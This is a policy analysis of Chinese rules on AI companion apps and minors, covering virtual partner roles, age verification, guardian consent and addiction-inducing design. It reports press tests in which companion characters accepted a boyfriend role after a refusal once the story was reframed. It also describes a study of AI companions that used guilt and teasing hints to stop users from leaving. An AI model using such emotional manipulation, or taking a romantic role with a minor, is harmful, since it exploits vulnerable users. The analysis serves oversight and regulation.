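In the simplest case, **the company sells the role**. Some of the eight apps that 羊城派 tested in August offered ready-made characters such as a jealous husband. One app had a "heartbeat mode" that promised more romantic tension, with five free uses a day and a charge of two virtual coins for each further use. A company that offers this to a minor is providing a virtual partner on any sensible interpretation. In September, the consumer council of Fujian province told platforms not to offer AI lovers to minors, according to Fujian Daily's *莫让未成年人迷失于AI情感陪伴* (2026). Once the company knows the user's age, it can prevent this fairly easily by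 searching its catalogue, tags and price list for partners and relatives, and removing them from the minor mode before any conversation begins.

Alternatively, **the user writes the role**. A 15-year-old girl might open a blank character form and type, "You are my boyfriend and we have been together for a year." The company's model then generates all the boyfriend's lines, and the company may charge for them. The company could say that it provided only a writing tool, but it is more natural to say that the girl requested a virtual partner and the company provided one. If an adult user creates the boyfriend and publishes him for others, the draft could make that adult responsible too. In 段 and colleagues' reading, "service users" must review content just as providers must. A girl who writes a boyfriend only for herself isn't providing anything to anyone else.

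A company can screen the character description before the chat starts and refuse roles such as husband or mother. It can also screen the user's later messages, but checking each one separately isn't enough. In Southern Metropolis Daily's test, several characters refused a direct request to be the tester's boyfriend, then accepted the role after the tester changed the surrounding story. The tester had earlier claimed to be a minor, but none of the apps ended the role play for that reason. A better filter would track both the user's age and the refused role throughout the conversation.

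Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Feng that the big platforms had so many user-made characters that they couldn't easily inspect each one, so they closed the feature to be safe.

In the last situation, **a general assistant gradually becomes a romantic partner**, although the user didn't choose one at the start. For example, a pupil asks for help with an essay, returns the next day to complain about a friend, and a month later is calling the assistant "darling". 羊城派 found something similar in a mode for minors that offered stories about studying and making desserts. When a reporter played the lover of a character in a story about a young inventor, the character went along with some reluctance and called the reporter "husband". When Southern Metropolis Daily's tester asked a character designed to give compliments to be their partner, it avoided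 the request at first. After more conversation it agreed, then demanded that the tester promise not to like anyone else.

The ban does not require intent, so a strict regulator could treat a single reply in the role of a boyfriend as a breach. That would be harsh on a company whose model made one mistake. A more workable reading is that a company provides the relationship once its system adopts the role and keeps playing it, especially if a memory feature carries the role from one day to the next. Zhang similarly told 冯 that an assistant would break the rules if it quietly acquired "emotional memory" and became a companion as the chat went on. She also said that companies have no numerical thresholds for deciding when to intervene over addiction or a user's emotional state. They have none for drift into intimacy either.

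Drift is the hardest of the three to detect, because there may be no character description and no single revealing message. A company would have to look for signs that build up over time, such as pet names, promises of exclusivity or references to a shared past. It would make mistakes, and might flag a pupil rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with an assistant or one asking for advice on talking to a boy she likes. Reading months of private messages to tell these cases apart would also be intrusive, and the Measures require companies to protect users' privacy while they identify minors and risks.

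A company can control what its system says more easily than how a user feels about it. It can train an assistant to decline the role of partner or relative whenever a minor suggests it, and stop the memory feature from storing such a role. A 14-year-old could still fall in love with a maths tutor that is always patient with her, but the company hasn't provided a virtual boyfriend if the tutor never answers as one.

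## How a service would find out that a user is a minor

The Interim Measures require companies to identify minors but don't specify how. It is less clear whether the draft requires this too. Digital Policy Alert classifies the draft as an age verification requirement, but its summary describes no duty to identify minors.

### What the rules require

Two provisions in the draft come close to an age check. The first requires a guardian's consent to model a digital human on the data of a child under 14. This protects the child whose face is used for an avatar, but it doesn't identify a child who chats with an avatar of somebody else. The second is "dynamic identity verification", which Ma lists among the steps that providers would have to take once they discover illegal activity. By then the breach has already happened, and a company that never asked about age would have trouble discovering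 this sort of breach. Beijing's draft local standard for digital humans calls for real-name authentication of the digital human's own account on social apps, but it has no method for checking the age of the person talking to it.

The Interim Measures are more demanding. Under Article 12, in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, companies must require users to register and provide necessary information such as their age and the contact details of a guardian or emergency contact. Article 14 requires companies to take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting users' privacy. When a company identifies a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other measures under national rules, and offer a way to appeal. It needs a guardian's consent to provide the service to a child under 14 and to process the child's personal information (Article 17).

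The wording of Article 14 leaves room for both age verification, which establishes someone's age from an identity record or document, and age estimation, which infers a probable age from a face, a voice or behaviour. Latham & Watkins's summary of the requirement as "mandatory age verification mechanisms" is therefore a little too strong, and the firm's own table of duties mentions age verification only as an example. The Measures don't define "effective", so a company has to guess how many mistakes the regulator will tolerate.

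Many avatar services already had to identify their users. Latham & Watkins point out that the deep synthesis rules require real-identity verification. But those rules accept a mobile phone number as proof of identity, and a phone number is weak evidence of age.

### Declared ages, phone numbers and identity numbers

The Cybersecurity Association of China's voluntary *Guidelines for Providing Generative Artificial Intelligence Services to Minors* (2025) suggest most of the available methods: real-name checks based on a phone or identity number, a pop-up asking the user's age, and automated recognition of minors. Game companies can also use a national electronic identity system for minors. The guidelines took effect in December 2025, and the companies behind Maoxiang and Xingye helped draft them.

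The simplest method is a pop-up that asks for the user's date of birth, or whether they are over 18, and accepts the answer without checking it. This identifies minors who answer honestly, but it gives them a good reason to lie. One minor told Beijing Daily that after they chose "under 18", the AI characters from their earlier conversations disappeared and they couldn't undo the choice. Some apps don't let minors answer honestly. In August, Beijing News found one whose youngest selectable age was 18.

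With phone registration, the user types in a code that the app sends by text message, which proves that the user can read messages sent to that number. Chinese mobile carriers register each number to a named person, but the app can't identify that person from the code alone. To do so, the company would also have to collect a name and an identity number, and check with a matching service that they belong with the phone number. Even a match may give the wrong age, because parents often register their children's phone numbers in their own names.

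An identity number gives much better information about age. The user enters a name and an 18-digit number, eight digits of which are the holder's date of birth. The company sends both to a service that checks them against official records and reports whether they match. A match proves that a person with that name and number exists, and the number shows that person's age, but the check doesn't prove that this person is the user. A 13-year-old who copies the name and number from her mother's identity card will pass as an adult.

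The national online identity service makes it harder for a child to copy an adult's identity details. It gained a legal basis in July 2025 under rules from the Ministry of Public Security and five other agencies. A user applies through a government app, which checks an identity document and the applicant's face, then issues a "network number" of letters and digits and a matching digital certificate. When the user logs in to a participating company's service, the government platform confirms the user's identity without the company needing to see the name or identity number. Children under 14 need a guardian to apply for them. Enrolment is voluntary, and the service doesn't help with apps that don't accept it. The credential shows that the right person enrolled, but a child who can unlock a parent's phone may still be able to use it.

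### What companion apps have introduced

In Southern Metropolis Daily's test on the eve of the Interim Measures, only two of the ten apps had a way of checking minors' identity. One, talkmaker, asked users their age at registration. Those who ticked "over 18" had to enter a real name and identity number, and the rest went straight to minor mode. When the reporter told the other, Zhumengdao, "I'm a 12-year-old student", it immediately asked for confirmation of age and started a real-name check. Most of the other eight apps required only a code sent by text message. One of them, Pengpeng, let the reporter start a romance with a character without opening an account.

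Some companies tightened their checks when the rules took effect. Beijing Daily reported on 16 July that EVE and MoMood were requiring identity checks. MoMood asked whether the user was 18, and anyone who said yes had to supply a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Sixth Tone reported that several other chatbots also began asking for identity documents as users arrived from Doubao and Qwen, which had closed their companion features. But Beijing Daily's reporter could still sign up for Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao and start chatting without an identity check.

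A month later, Beijing News tested eight apps (羊城派 also carried the results). Two required a real-name check before opening adult mode, but neither compared the user's face with the identity record. The other six showed a pop-up about minor mode, and users could enter adult mode by tapping "I understand".

The newspapers tested different sets of apps, and two out of eight isn't meaningfully different from two out of ten, so these results don't show a trend. The companies also seem to have introduced checks gradually. The Beijing News reporters met no compulsory check on one app, but a ninth-grader who had used it for almost three years said her version required one. Some minors told Beijing Daily that the requirement appeared only after they updated their app. A reporter testing on one phone could easily miss a check that other users were already seeing.

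The compulsory check didn't stop the ninth-grader, who had three adult accounts and one minor's account. When the app required real names, she entered the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister. Her parents don't know. Beijing Daily found other young users on social media recommending the use of a parent's identity card and hoping that the apps wouldn't introduce face scans.

These anecdotes and small press tests show that evasion is easy, but not how common it is. Neither the companies nor the CAC appears to have published the share of minors who get through, or how accurately any app recognises them.

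### Who is holding the phone

All three of the ninth-grader's adult accounts had passed a real-name check, and in the company's records they presumably appear to belong to three adults. The check linked each account to an adult's identity but didn't confirm that the adult was the person using it.

The same thing can happen without any deception at registration. A father might verify his own account honestly, and his daughter might later pick up his tablet. On EVE's home page, the operator asks guardians not to give children a device on which an adult has already completed the check, and to keep their own identity details and payment methods safe. This is sensible advice, but it relies on parents, many of whom don't know the app is on the device.

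Face matching partly solves this. The app asks the user to look into the camera and perhaps to blink or turn, so that a printed photograph won't work. Software then converts the face into measurements and compares them with those from the official identity photograph. If they are similar enough, the person in front of the camera is probably the person on the record. This would have stopped the ninth-grader from getting through with only her father's number.

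A willing parent can still defeat a face check by scanning their own face and handing the phone back. A 17-year-old might also pass as her 19-year-old sister if the two look very alike, and someone could show the camera a computer-generated face. The draft's ban on using digital humans to bypass identity verification, which GDN Online reported, would help a little against generated faces, but it wouldn't cover a parent's scan because no digital human is involved.

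A service that scans a user's face only at registration also can't tell who uses the account later. Zhang Shule, a technology commentator interviewed by Beijing Daily, suggests occasional face checks for suspicious accounts, such as those active mainly after school and in the holidays. Since 2021, Tencent has asked for face scans from some adult accounts that play its games late at night. Repeated checks make borrowing an account much more troublesome, since the parent has to be available every time. They also annoy adults who play or chat at the same hours as teenagers.

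### Estimating age from a face or a conversation

Age estimation tries to answer a narrower question. The company doesn't need to know who the user is, only roughly how old.

To estimate a user's age, the app takes a picture of their face, and a model trained on faces of known age returns a number, such as 20.4. The company then compares this number with a threshold. But faces don't visibly change when people turn 18. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate of six algorithms was wrong by about three years on average when it estimated ages from visa photographs. An error of that size hardly matters for a 45-year-old, but it makes the result close to useless on its own for users between about 15 and 21, the age group for which the company most needs it.

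A company can compensate by setting the threshold higher. If everyone who looks younger than 22 has to show an identity document, few 16-year-olds will get through by looking old for their age, but many 19- and 20-year-olds will have to prove that they are adults. The under-14 rule creates the same difficulty at a younger age. Telling a 13-year-old from a 14-year-old is probably harder than telling a minor from an adult, because children of the same age can be at very different stages of puberty.

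A service can estimate age from behaviour, using signs such as vocabulary, voice, login times and what users say about themselves. Maoxiang already does this in some form. A user told Beijing Daily that they received a warning that they might be a minor after mentioning that they had grown and were 170 centimetres tall this year. The reporter got the same warning after claiming to be 13. But the user could close the warning and keep chatting. If Maoxiang treats such users as identified minors, Article 14 requires more than a warning.

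Conversation is also ambiguous evidence of age. An adult role-playing a school romance may write "I'm 17", and a mother may paste in her son's homework. Children can learn which remarks trigger restrictions and stop making them. A new user has no history to analyse, so if a girl asks a digital human to be her boyfriend in her first message, the company could break the ban before it has any idea of her age.

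Liu Xiaochun, a law professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more hopeful about automated recognition. In *从限制到调控*, Liu (2025) argues that minor modes have worked poorly partly because companies lack information about their users, and that AI makes such information easier to process. That seems right for children who chat for hours every day and reveal their age in many small ways. It is less convincing for a 17-year-old who writes like a 19-year-old. Liu also argues from what the technology could do and cites no measured error rate for companion apps.

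### An illustration with a million users

Error rates that sound low can affect many people. Suppose, for illustration, that a companion app has 1,000,000 users, 150,000 of them minors. Its age estimator identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 8% of the adults.

- Of the 150,000 minors, it catches 135,000 and misses 15,000.
- Of the 850,000 adults, it wrongly flags 68,000.

The app has now flagged 203,000 people, a third of whom are adults. If it moves everyone flagged into minor mode, 68,000 adults lose features they are legally entitled to use.

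The obvious remedy is to let flagged users prove their age with a name and an identity number. This example assumes, for simplicity, that every flagged adult succeeds and that one flagged minor in five enters a parent's details. All 68,000 adults get their accounts back, but so do 27,000 of the flagged minors. The 15,000 minors the estimator missed are unaffected because they were never flagged. The table compares this with an identity check for everyone who claims to be an adult, again assuming that one minor in five uses a parent's details.

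| Method | Minors in the adult version | Adults stuck in minor mode | Identity numbers submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator alone | 15,000 | 68,000 | 0 |
| Estimator, then an identity check for flagged users | 42,000 | 0 | 95,000 |
| Identity check for everyone claiming to be an adult | 30,000 | 0 | 880,000 |

Adding the identity check therefore helps adults but protects minors less well than the estimator alone, because it gives children a way around the estimator. The company can't remove the appeal, because Article 14 requires one, but it can make the appeal harder to fake. Matching the face to the identity record would stop most of the 27,000, apart from those with a cooperative parent, but would do nothing about the 15,000.

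Checking everyone lets in 12,000 fewer minors than checking only flagged users, but the company collects 785,000 more identity numbers. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the 12,000 would suffer and how well the company protects the identity numbers. It also depends heavily on the share of minors who borrow an identity number, which is invented here. If that share were two in five, checking everyone would let in 60,000 minors, and checking only flagged users would let in 69,000.

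A service that few minors use would wrongly flag many more adults for each minor it found. If only 20,000 of the million users were minors, the same estimator would catch 18,000 of them and flag 78,400 adults, so about four in five of those flagged would be adults.

A company might not notice how many minors its age estimator misses, because those minors have every reason to keep quiet, while adults wrongly flagged as minors will complain when their access is restricted. If the company adjusts the estimator in response to complaints, it will tend to flag fewer people and so miss more minors. To measure the misses, it would need to test the estimator on users whose ages it knows by other means.

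### Settings on the child's own phone

Another approach is to let a parent, who already knows the child's age, enter it once on the phone. An appendix to the Cybersecurity Association's guidelines explains how this could work. A guardian turns on the phone's minor mode, which can only be turned off with the guardian's password, fingerprint or face. The phone also blocks workarounds such as changing the clock or restoring the factory settings without the guardian's approval. Phones, apps and app stores can share data so that they all switch to minor mode together.

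A companion app that received such a signal could block the child from romantic characters without asking for an identity number. The signal would also be tied to the phone the child uses, rather than to an account as a name check is. This would help considerably in the ninth-grader's case, because her father's identity number wouldn't change the setting on her phone.

The method fails when the parent never turns the setting on or the child uses a device without it, such as an old phone or the family tablet. In either case, the app receives no signal. Most phones that send no signal presumably belong to adults, but some belong to children, so the app can't treat a missing signal as proof that the user is an adult. Data sharing between phones and apps is also voluntary under the guidelines, so a company that relied on the setting alone would have difficulty calling its measures effective.

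### Proving that an adult is the guardian

If a user is under 14, the company needs to work out the child's age and get consent from a parent or other guardian before it can offer a service such as a friendly AI storyteller.

In minor mode, Xingye asks for the guardian's name, identity number and phone number, according to Beijing Daily. If the company checks the name against the identity number, it can confirm that the person exists and is an adult, but not that the person is the child's guardian or has consented. A 12-year-old could enter his mother's name and identity number with the number of his own spare phone. A confirmation code would then go to him, and he could consent on her behalf.

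To verify a guardian's consent properly, a company would have to establish that the adult is who she claims to be, that she is this child's guardian, and that she herself agreed. A face match would deal with her identity, and a message that she has to confirm after the match would deal with her agreement. The family relationship is harder to prove. A birth certificate names the parents, and a household register, the booklet in which the police record who belongs to a household, often shows how a child is related to its head. A guardian who isn't a parent might need a court order or a document from the local authorities. But a photograph of a household register can reveal the whole family's names, birth dates and identity numbers, which is a lot to hand over so that a child can hear a story. Documents can also fail to prove guardianship, for example when divorced parents live in separate households.

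Many children in China live with their grandparents while their parents work in distant cities. Under the Civil Code, the parents normally remain the guardians, so a father in another city can give valid consent. Looking after the child doesn't by itself entitle a grandmother to do so, even if she sees him talking to the app every evening. A company that accepted consent from any adult in the home would make the process easier for these families but would not meet the requirement.

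The national online identity service could in principle spare families the paperwork. A guardian has to apply on behalf of a child under 14, so the service should have a record connecting the two, and it could confirm the connection to a company without disclosing the documents. This would work only for enrolled families, and the service's published rules don't require it to confirm such connections.

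The final Interim Measures removed a consent problem that the December draft would have created. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, a newsletter article about that draft, noted that a company handling a 16-year-old's data would have needed the teenager's consent under data law and the guardian's consent under the new rules. Article 17 of the final text requires a guardian's consent only for children under 14. The newsletter article also described a conflict that can still arise, in which a parent demands the deletion of a 15-year-old's chats with a virtual companion against the teenager's wishes. Article 72 of the Law on the Protection of Minors allows both minors and their guardians to request deletion of the minor's personal information, but doesn't specify what a company should do when they disagree.

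### Privacy and the age band

The main objection to checking every user's identity is the risk to privacy. People tell companion apps things they wouldn't tell their families, and if every account has a name and an identity number, a single leak could show who discussed a miscarriage or an affair. Leaked conversations are harder to connect to real people when the app knows its users only by nickname. The objection applies mostly to adults, who have to give up their anonymity so that the company can find the minors.

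Estimating age also requires personal data. A system that infers age from conversation has to analyse private messages, including those of adults who are never flagged as possible minors. Facial age estimation needs a picture of the user, although the user's phone could process it and send the company only the result.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, whose main articles are reproduced in the Cybersecurity Association's guidelines, restricts what companies may collect for these checks. Article 28 classes biometric data and all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, so a company may process them only for a specific purpose, when sufficiently necessary, and with strict protection. Article 29 requires separate consent, so general agreement to the terms of service isn't enough. The company must also assess the effects on privacy beforehand and keep the data no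 longer than the purpose requires.

The rules on face recognition, in force since June 2025, go further. If another method would achieve the same purpose, a company may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity, and it must offer a reasonable alternative to anyone who refuses a scan. Scanning a child under 14 requires a guardian's consent, and the data should normally stay on the device that captured it. So a company that wants to stop people using borrowed identity numbers can't simply make a face scan compulsory. It could reasonably argue that no other method shows who is holding the phone, but a regulator might answer that the national identity service is an adequate alternative. It is less clear how far these rules apply to face-based age estimation, because they define face recognition as a way of identifying individuals. Even if the rules don't apply, the picture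 would still be personal information.

If an age estimator wrongly flags an adult as a minor, the adult may also be able to use Article 24 of the data law. It allows people to demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and to refuse a decision made by automation alone. A user who loses a digital companion after two years might consider that a major effect, but a court could well disagree.

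Supporters of age checks can answer much of the privacy objection by pointing out that a company needs only a user's age band. A trusted service could check the identity document and tell the app that the user is 18 or over, without passing on a name, ID number or date of birth. The national identity service already works partly this way. Its rules require it to report only the result of a check when the company has no legal need to keep the identity details. If the app stored only the age band, a leak of its chats would not also expose a list of users' names.

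But the bands would have to match the law. The association's guidelines divide minors' content at the ages of 3, 8, 12, 16 and 18. Knowing only that a child was between 12 and 16 wouldn't establish whether an app needed a guardian's consent, because that depends on whether the child is under 14. Zhumengdao avoids the same problem with its 9-to-15 band by asking all minors to register a guardian. Three bands would be enough for the Interim Measures: under 14, 14 to 17, and adult.

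Age bands also move some of the privacy risk to whoever issues them. If the app contacts the issuer at every login, the issuer could record who uses a companion app and how often. When the Chinese authorities proposed the national identity service in 2024, critics including Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected that it would make it easier for the state to track people's online activity. A credential that stayed on the phone and proved the user's age without contacting the issuer would reduce this risk. Like a name check, though, it would not detect a girl using her father's phone and password, because it would only confirm that the phone's owner was over 18.

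## What inducing addiction means, and what a service must do about it

The draft's minors clause forbids services that induce minors to become addicted, as well as virtual intimate relationships. A company that removes every virtual boyfriend and big brother from a 15-year-old's app may still offer her a friendly study partner, but not one that induces addiction. The published summaries of the draft don't define addiction, and neither does シティユーワ法律事務所's full translation of the Interim Measures.

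The Chinese word translated here as "addiction" is 沉迷 (*chenmi*), which means being absorbed in something to excess. It is broader than 成瘾 (*chengyin*), the medical term. Article 74 of the Law on the Protection of Minors already forbids online products and services that induce minors to become addicted, and the draft repeats the rule for digital humans.

### Long use, compulsion, dependence and design

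People use "addiction" to mean several things, including long use and compulsive use. A pupil who practises spoken English with an avatar for three hours before an exam may have no problem. Her use becomes compulsive if she can't stop when she wants to, or carries on while her sleep and schoolwork suffer. The World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder is similar, requiring loss of control, priority for gaming over other activities and continued play despite harm, normally for at least a year. There is no equivalent diagnosis for chatbot use.

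Emotional dependence means relying on an avatar for support in a way that displaces other people or is hard to give up. It can develop with only 20 minutes of use a day. An inducing design is a product feature that pushes users towards long use, compulsion or dependence, such as an avatar that sulks whenever a child logs off.

The ninth-grader with four accounts shows how these overlap, since she reports both long use and dependence. She told Beijing News that she chats for two or three hours on school days and at least five in the holidays, often exchanging more than a thousand lines at a time. She also said she depends on her characters emotionally and can hardly find a friend or partner in real life who thinks so much like her. The article doesn't establish whether she has tried to stop and failed, or how much of her attachment the app's design caused.

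Surveys blur the same distinctions. *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), a Zhejiang Daily commentary by 董碧辉, lists absorption, withdrawal and loss of control as typical symptoms of addiction to human-like AI. It cites a Wenzhou hospital's survey of more than 40,000 pupils, about 13% of whom used AI so much that it disrupted their normal lives. This measure is closer to compulsion than a count of hours would be, but it covers AI in general, so homework tools could account for some of the disruption.

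The draft forbids only the inducing design, so a teenager's long weekend with an avatar doesn't by itself put the company in breach.

### What would prove inducement

A regulator could try to prove inducement from what the company intended, how its product works or what happened to its users. The Interim Measures contain traces of all three approaches.

Intention matters most under Article 10, which forbids companies from making inducing addiction and dependence a goal of their service. The December version, in Geopolitechs' translation, forbade it as a "design objective". The new wording is probably a little wider, because a company can adopt a goal after launch by tuning a product it designed for something else. But few companies would write down that they want to addict teenagers. A regulator would more likely find a target for minutes per user, which an ordinary business might also set.

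Article 8 depends more on outcomes. English summaries differ on whether excessive flattery, induced dependence and damage to real relationships must occur together. Latham & Watkins joins them with "and", while Economic Information Daily uses "or", which would make each a separate breach. The Japanese translation and the Chinese wording quoted by 段 and colleagues both present them as one chain. On that reading, the regulator would need evidence that a girl's friendships or family life had suffered and that the flattery had contributed.

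The draft's ban on inducing addiction in minors has no such requirement. The item on harmful content offers one clue to what inducing means. According to the state radio report, it covers information that may "trigger or induce" unsafe acts and the other listed harms. If the drafters treated triggering and inducing as different, then inducing addiction should mean that the company draws the child in somehow, as well as causing the addiction.

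This makes a design feature the most natural thing to look for. Outcomes alone are poor evidence, because lonely children may both use companions more and become dependent more easily, whatever the design. A company can separate the effect of design from that of loneliness by experiment. Suppose an app randomly shows half of its teenage users a plain goodbye and the other half a promise of a secret if they stay. If 6% of the first group and 18% of the second are still chatting half an hour later, the difference comes from the message. Technology companies routinely run tests like this, so they may already have the best evidence of inducement.

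Regulators have some ways to assess whether a service induces addiction. Article 23 of the Interim Measures requires safety assessments to cover users' ages and how long they use the service, and the logs required by the draft would also help. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, told 钟 that pop-ups and a minor mode don't by themselves show that a platform has done its duty. Yao would also ask whether the design encourages continued interaction and deepens dependence, and whether the company acts effectively when it finds a risk. That seems the right test, but it is hard to apply to an avatar's constant patience, which may be its most absorbing feature and which a regulator could hardly order a company to remove.

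### Spending, religion and harmful content

The rest of the clause, which the Reuters story reduced to "misleading" children, covers money, religious belief and several kinds of harmful content.

The draft forbids services that induce minors to spend excessively, but the published accounts give no figure for "excessively". A Beijing News reporter exchanged 11 messages with a character in one app's minor mode and received three suggestions to spend virtual coins. One was for 350 coins, about 3.50 yuan, to look at cards in the character's "secret space". That price is not excessive, but three sales pitches in 11 messages, from a character the child likes, look like inducement. A monthly cap would limit how much the child spends without reducing the number of pitches.

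Some users of these apps also complained that characters had become cold or forgetful and that a normal conversation now cost extra. The companies may have had other reasons for the change, including the cost of running their models. But if a company deliberately made a teenager's favourite character worse and then charged her to restore its old personality, that would be among the clearest cases of inducement.

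The item on **religion** forbids inducing minors to adopt a religion. China's 2022 rules on online religious information already contain a similar ban. A digital monk who explains Buddhist history to a 13-year-old is giving information, but he would probably breach the clause if he asked her every evening to take vows and praised her when she agreed. A virtual temple that lets her light incense falls somewhere between the two. The Interim Measures have no equivalent item for minors, although Article 8 forbids illegal religious activities for everyone.

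The **harmful content** item, which requires only a possible effect, covers four kinds of information:

- **Unsafe acts:** an avatar films itself climbing onto a roof and dares viewers to do the same.
- **Breaches of social morality:** a character teaches a child how to humiliate a classmate online.
- **Extreme emotions:** a character threatens to die if the child stops talking to it.
- **Bad habits:** a glamorous character smokes or gambles. One character recommended on the adult home page of an app that Beijing News tested had a cigarette in his hand.

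These examples are invented except for the smoker. The draft would add social morality to the list in Article 8 of the Interim Measures, which is otherwise the same. If a regulator took the word "may" literally, the draft could cover much ordinary fiction, since a story in which a dog dies may well upset a ten-year-old badly. A sensible regulator would consider how severe the reaction was likely to be and whether the company could foresee it, but the draft's published wording doesn't require this.

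### The duties a designer has to build in

The draft has less detail on prevention than the Interim Measures. Huang traces the duty to run anti-addiction prompts to Article 15 but gives no interval or wording for them. Huang also writes that companies should not improperly obstruct users who leave or try too hard to keep them. Huang cites an article for most of the other requirements on the list but not for this one, so it may be Huang's advice as a lawyer rather than a provision in the draft.

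The Interim Measures certainly contain a rule on leaving, and several other duties that a designer can turn into software.

| Duty in the Interim Measures | What triggers it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder about time spent | Every two hours of continuous use | All users |
| Pop-up stating that AI generated the content | The company finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction | All users |
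| Prompt end to the conversation | The user asks to leave | All users |
| Minor mode, with regular reminders of reality and time limits | The company identifies the user as a minor | Minors |
| Risk alerts, usage summaries, character blocking and spending limits for guardians | The guardian uses the controls | Minors |

The two-hour reminder applies to all users, including adults who show no signs of dependence, because Article 18 puts it in a separate sentence with no such condition. Xinhua also lists it separately from the dependence warning, but Latham & Watkins includes it among the steps a company must take when a user shows signs of dependence. According to Geopolitechs, the December version would have required companies to tell users to take a break, while the final text only requires them to draw attention to the time. California's companion chatbot law requires a break reminder every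 three hours, but only for users the company knows to be minors.

The dependence warning is a strange remedy because it reminds users that the content comes from AI, which a 15-year-old who has used an app for two years presumably knows. It also works only if the company notices the problem. The December version would have required companies to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. The final text doesn't expressly require this, but Article 10 still requires companies to be able to warn of excessive dependence, so a company that ignores signs of it risks violating that article.

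Article 19 requires companies to let users exit easily through a button, a voice command or a typed keyword. Once a user asks to leave, the company must stop promptly and may not obstruct her by prolonging the interaction. The article doesn't settle whether saying "good night" counts as asking to leave. I think it should count, because people end conversations that way, and otherwise a company could comply by providing an exit button while its avatar begged the user not to press it.

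Article 14 requires minor mode to offer time limits but doesn't specify the number of hours, and apps have chosen very different limits. Beijing Daily found that Zhumengdao allowed minors 40 minutes a day, with a reminder to rest every 15 minutes, and capped top-ups at 50 yuan each and 200 yuan a month. An app in the Beijing News test allowed two hours a day and closed to minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The 50 and 200 yuan caps match those in China's 2019 gaming rules for players aged 8 to 15, and the 40-minute limit matches the daily phone limit that the CAC proposed in 2023 for children under 8.

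The text requires that guardians be able to see an overview of how a child uses the service, which could mean hours spent, characters used and purchases made. It doesn't require the company to show them the child's conversations. If a company did, the child might stop telling the avatar anything or move to another app.

### One evening with a permitted avatar

Xiaoyu, a hypothetical 15-year-old, uses an app with a digital study partner called Anning. Anning has a human face, talks about school and has never claimed to be a sister or girlfriend. Xiaoyu gave her real age, so the app runs in minor mode, with a two-hour daily limit and a 10 p.m. closing time. At 15 she doesn't need her mother's consent to use it, but her mother has set up the guardian controls.

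At 7 p.m. Xiaoyu opens the app and sees a notice that she is talking to AI. The draft would add a "digital human" label that stays on screen. At 7:30 she gets a message suggesting that she look up from the phone. The Interim Measures require regular reminders of this kind in minor mode, but the company chooses the interval.

At 7.45 Anning offers Xiaoyu a new classroom background for 6 yuan. Xiaoyu has already spent 18 yuan of the 20 yuan monthly limit her mother set, so the app refuses the payment. It would have let Anning make the same offer on the first of the month.

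At 8.10 Xiaoyu writes that she has stopped eating lunch with her classmates because Anning is better company. If the company's software identifies this as a sign of dependence, the company has to tell her in a pop-up that AI generated Anning's replies. The company might also alert her mother, although the Measures don't specify whether dependence is a "safety risk" that warrants an alert. If Xiaoyu had clearly threatened to harm herself, Article 13 would have required the company to step in and contact her guardian or emergency contact promptly.

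Just before 9 p.m. Xiaoyu says good night. Anning may say good night back, but may not say that it was about to tell her something important. At 9 the daily limit would have ended the chat anyway. Xiaoyu never sees the two-hour reminder, which is due only after more than two hours of continuous use. In an app that limits minors to two hours a day or less, the reminder mainly reaches adults and minors whom the company takes for adults.

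If Xiaoyu had logged in with her father's identity number, she would have had no daily limit, closing time or guardian controls. She could have chatted from 7 until 8.55, taken a break, and chatted again from 9.10 until 11.05. She might have spent three hours and 50 minutes chatting without getting a two-hour reminder, because the Measures don't define how long a break must be before use stops being "continuous". A company could prevent this by counting total time over the evening.

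It couldn't deal with a second app so easily. If Xiaoyu used up 40 minutes on each of four apps, she would spend two hours and 40 minutes with avatars and every company would have enforced its limit. Each would have only a fragment of the evidence that she was becoming dependent. A limit on the phone could count time across apps, but a parent has to turn it on. In Chengdu, which has over three million minors, new city rules will require parents to use minor modes, protective software or similar means to prevent online addiction from 1 January 2027, as China News Service reported in *成都新规获批* (2026).

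### Experiments on goodbyes

The rule on leaving has stronger evidence behind it than most of the others. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the AI responded with an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon or made the user feel guilty. Others hinted at something interesting the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. One app, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion that lets users leave.

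The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with an AI companion and said goodbye, and the companion replied with either a manipulative message or a neutral farewell. The most effective messages produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. People stayed mostly because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would abandon the app, which gives companies some commercial reason to avoid the cruder ones.

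Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, they could attribute the extra chatting to the design. This is very close to the proof a regulator would need that a design induces longer use. It doesn't prove addiction, because a few more minutes in one session may have no lasting effect, and the participants were American adults in a study, not Chinese teenagers on their own. Xin Yanyan mentioned similar foreign research in the Legal Affairs Reference interview and argued that long exposure could develop into a pathological emotional addiction, but the experiments were too short to test that.

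These findings suggest how to write the software check for Article 19. Hints about what the user would miss worked especially well, and they sound much friendlier than messages that make the user feel guilty. A filter that looked only for begging or reproach would therefore let through a message such as "By the way, I drew you a picture today."

### Do reminders and time limits work?

No trial of China's two-hour reminder seems to be public. Beijing Daily confirmed that Maoxiang and Zhumengdao had introduced it, but did not report what users did when it appeared. The closest evidence, from other products, suggests that simple pop-ups may not work well.

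*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined how real customers of a gambling website responded to pop-up messages. After 1,000 consecutive games, players saw a simple message stating how many games they had played and asking whether they wanted to continue. Only 0.67% stopped. A fuller version, which compared them with other players and addressed common false beliefs about gambling, doubled this to 1.39%, but almost everyone still kept playing. Heavy gamblers are unusually hard to stop, though, so a pop-up might work better on a teenager who has merely lost track of time.

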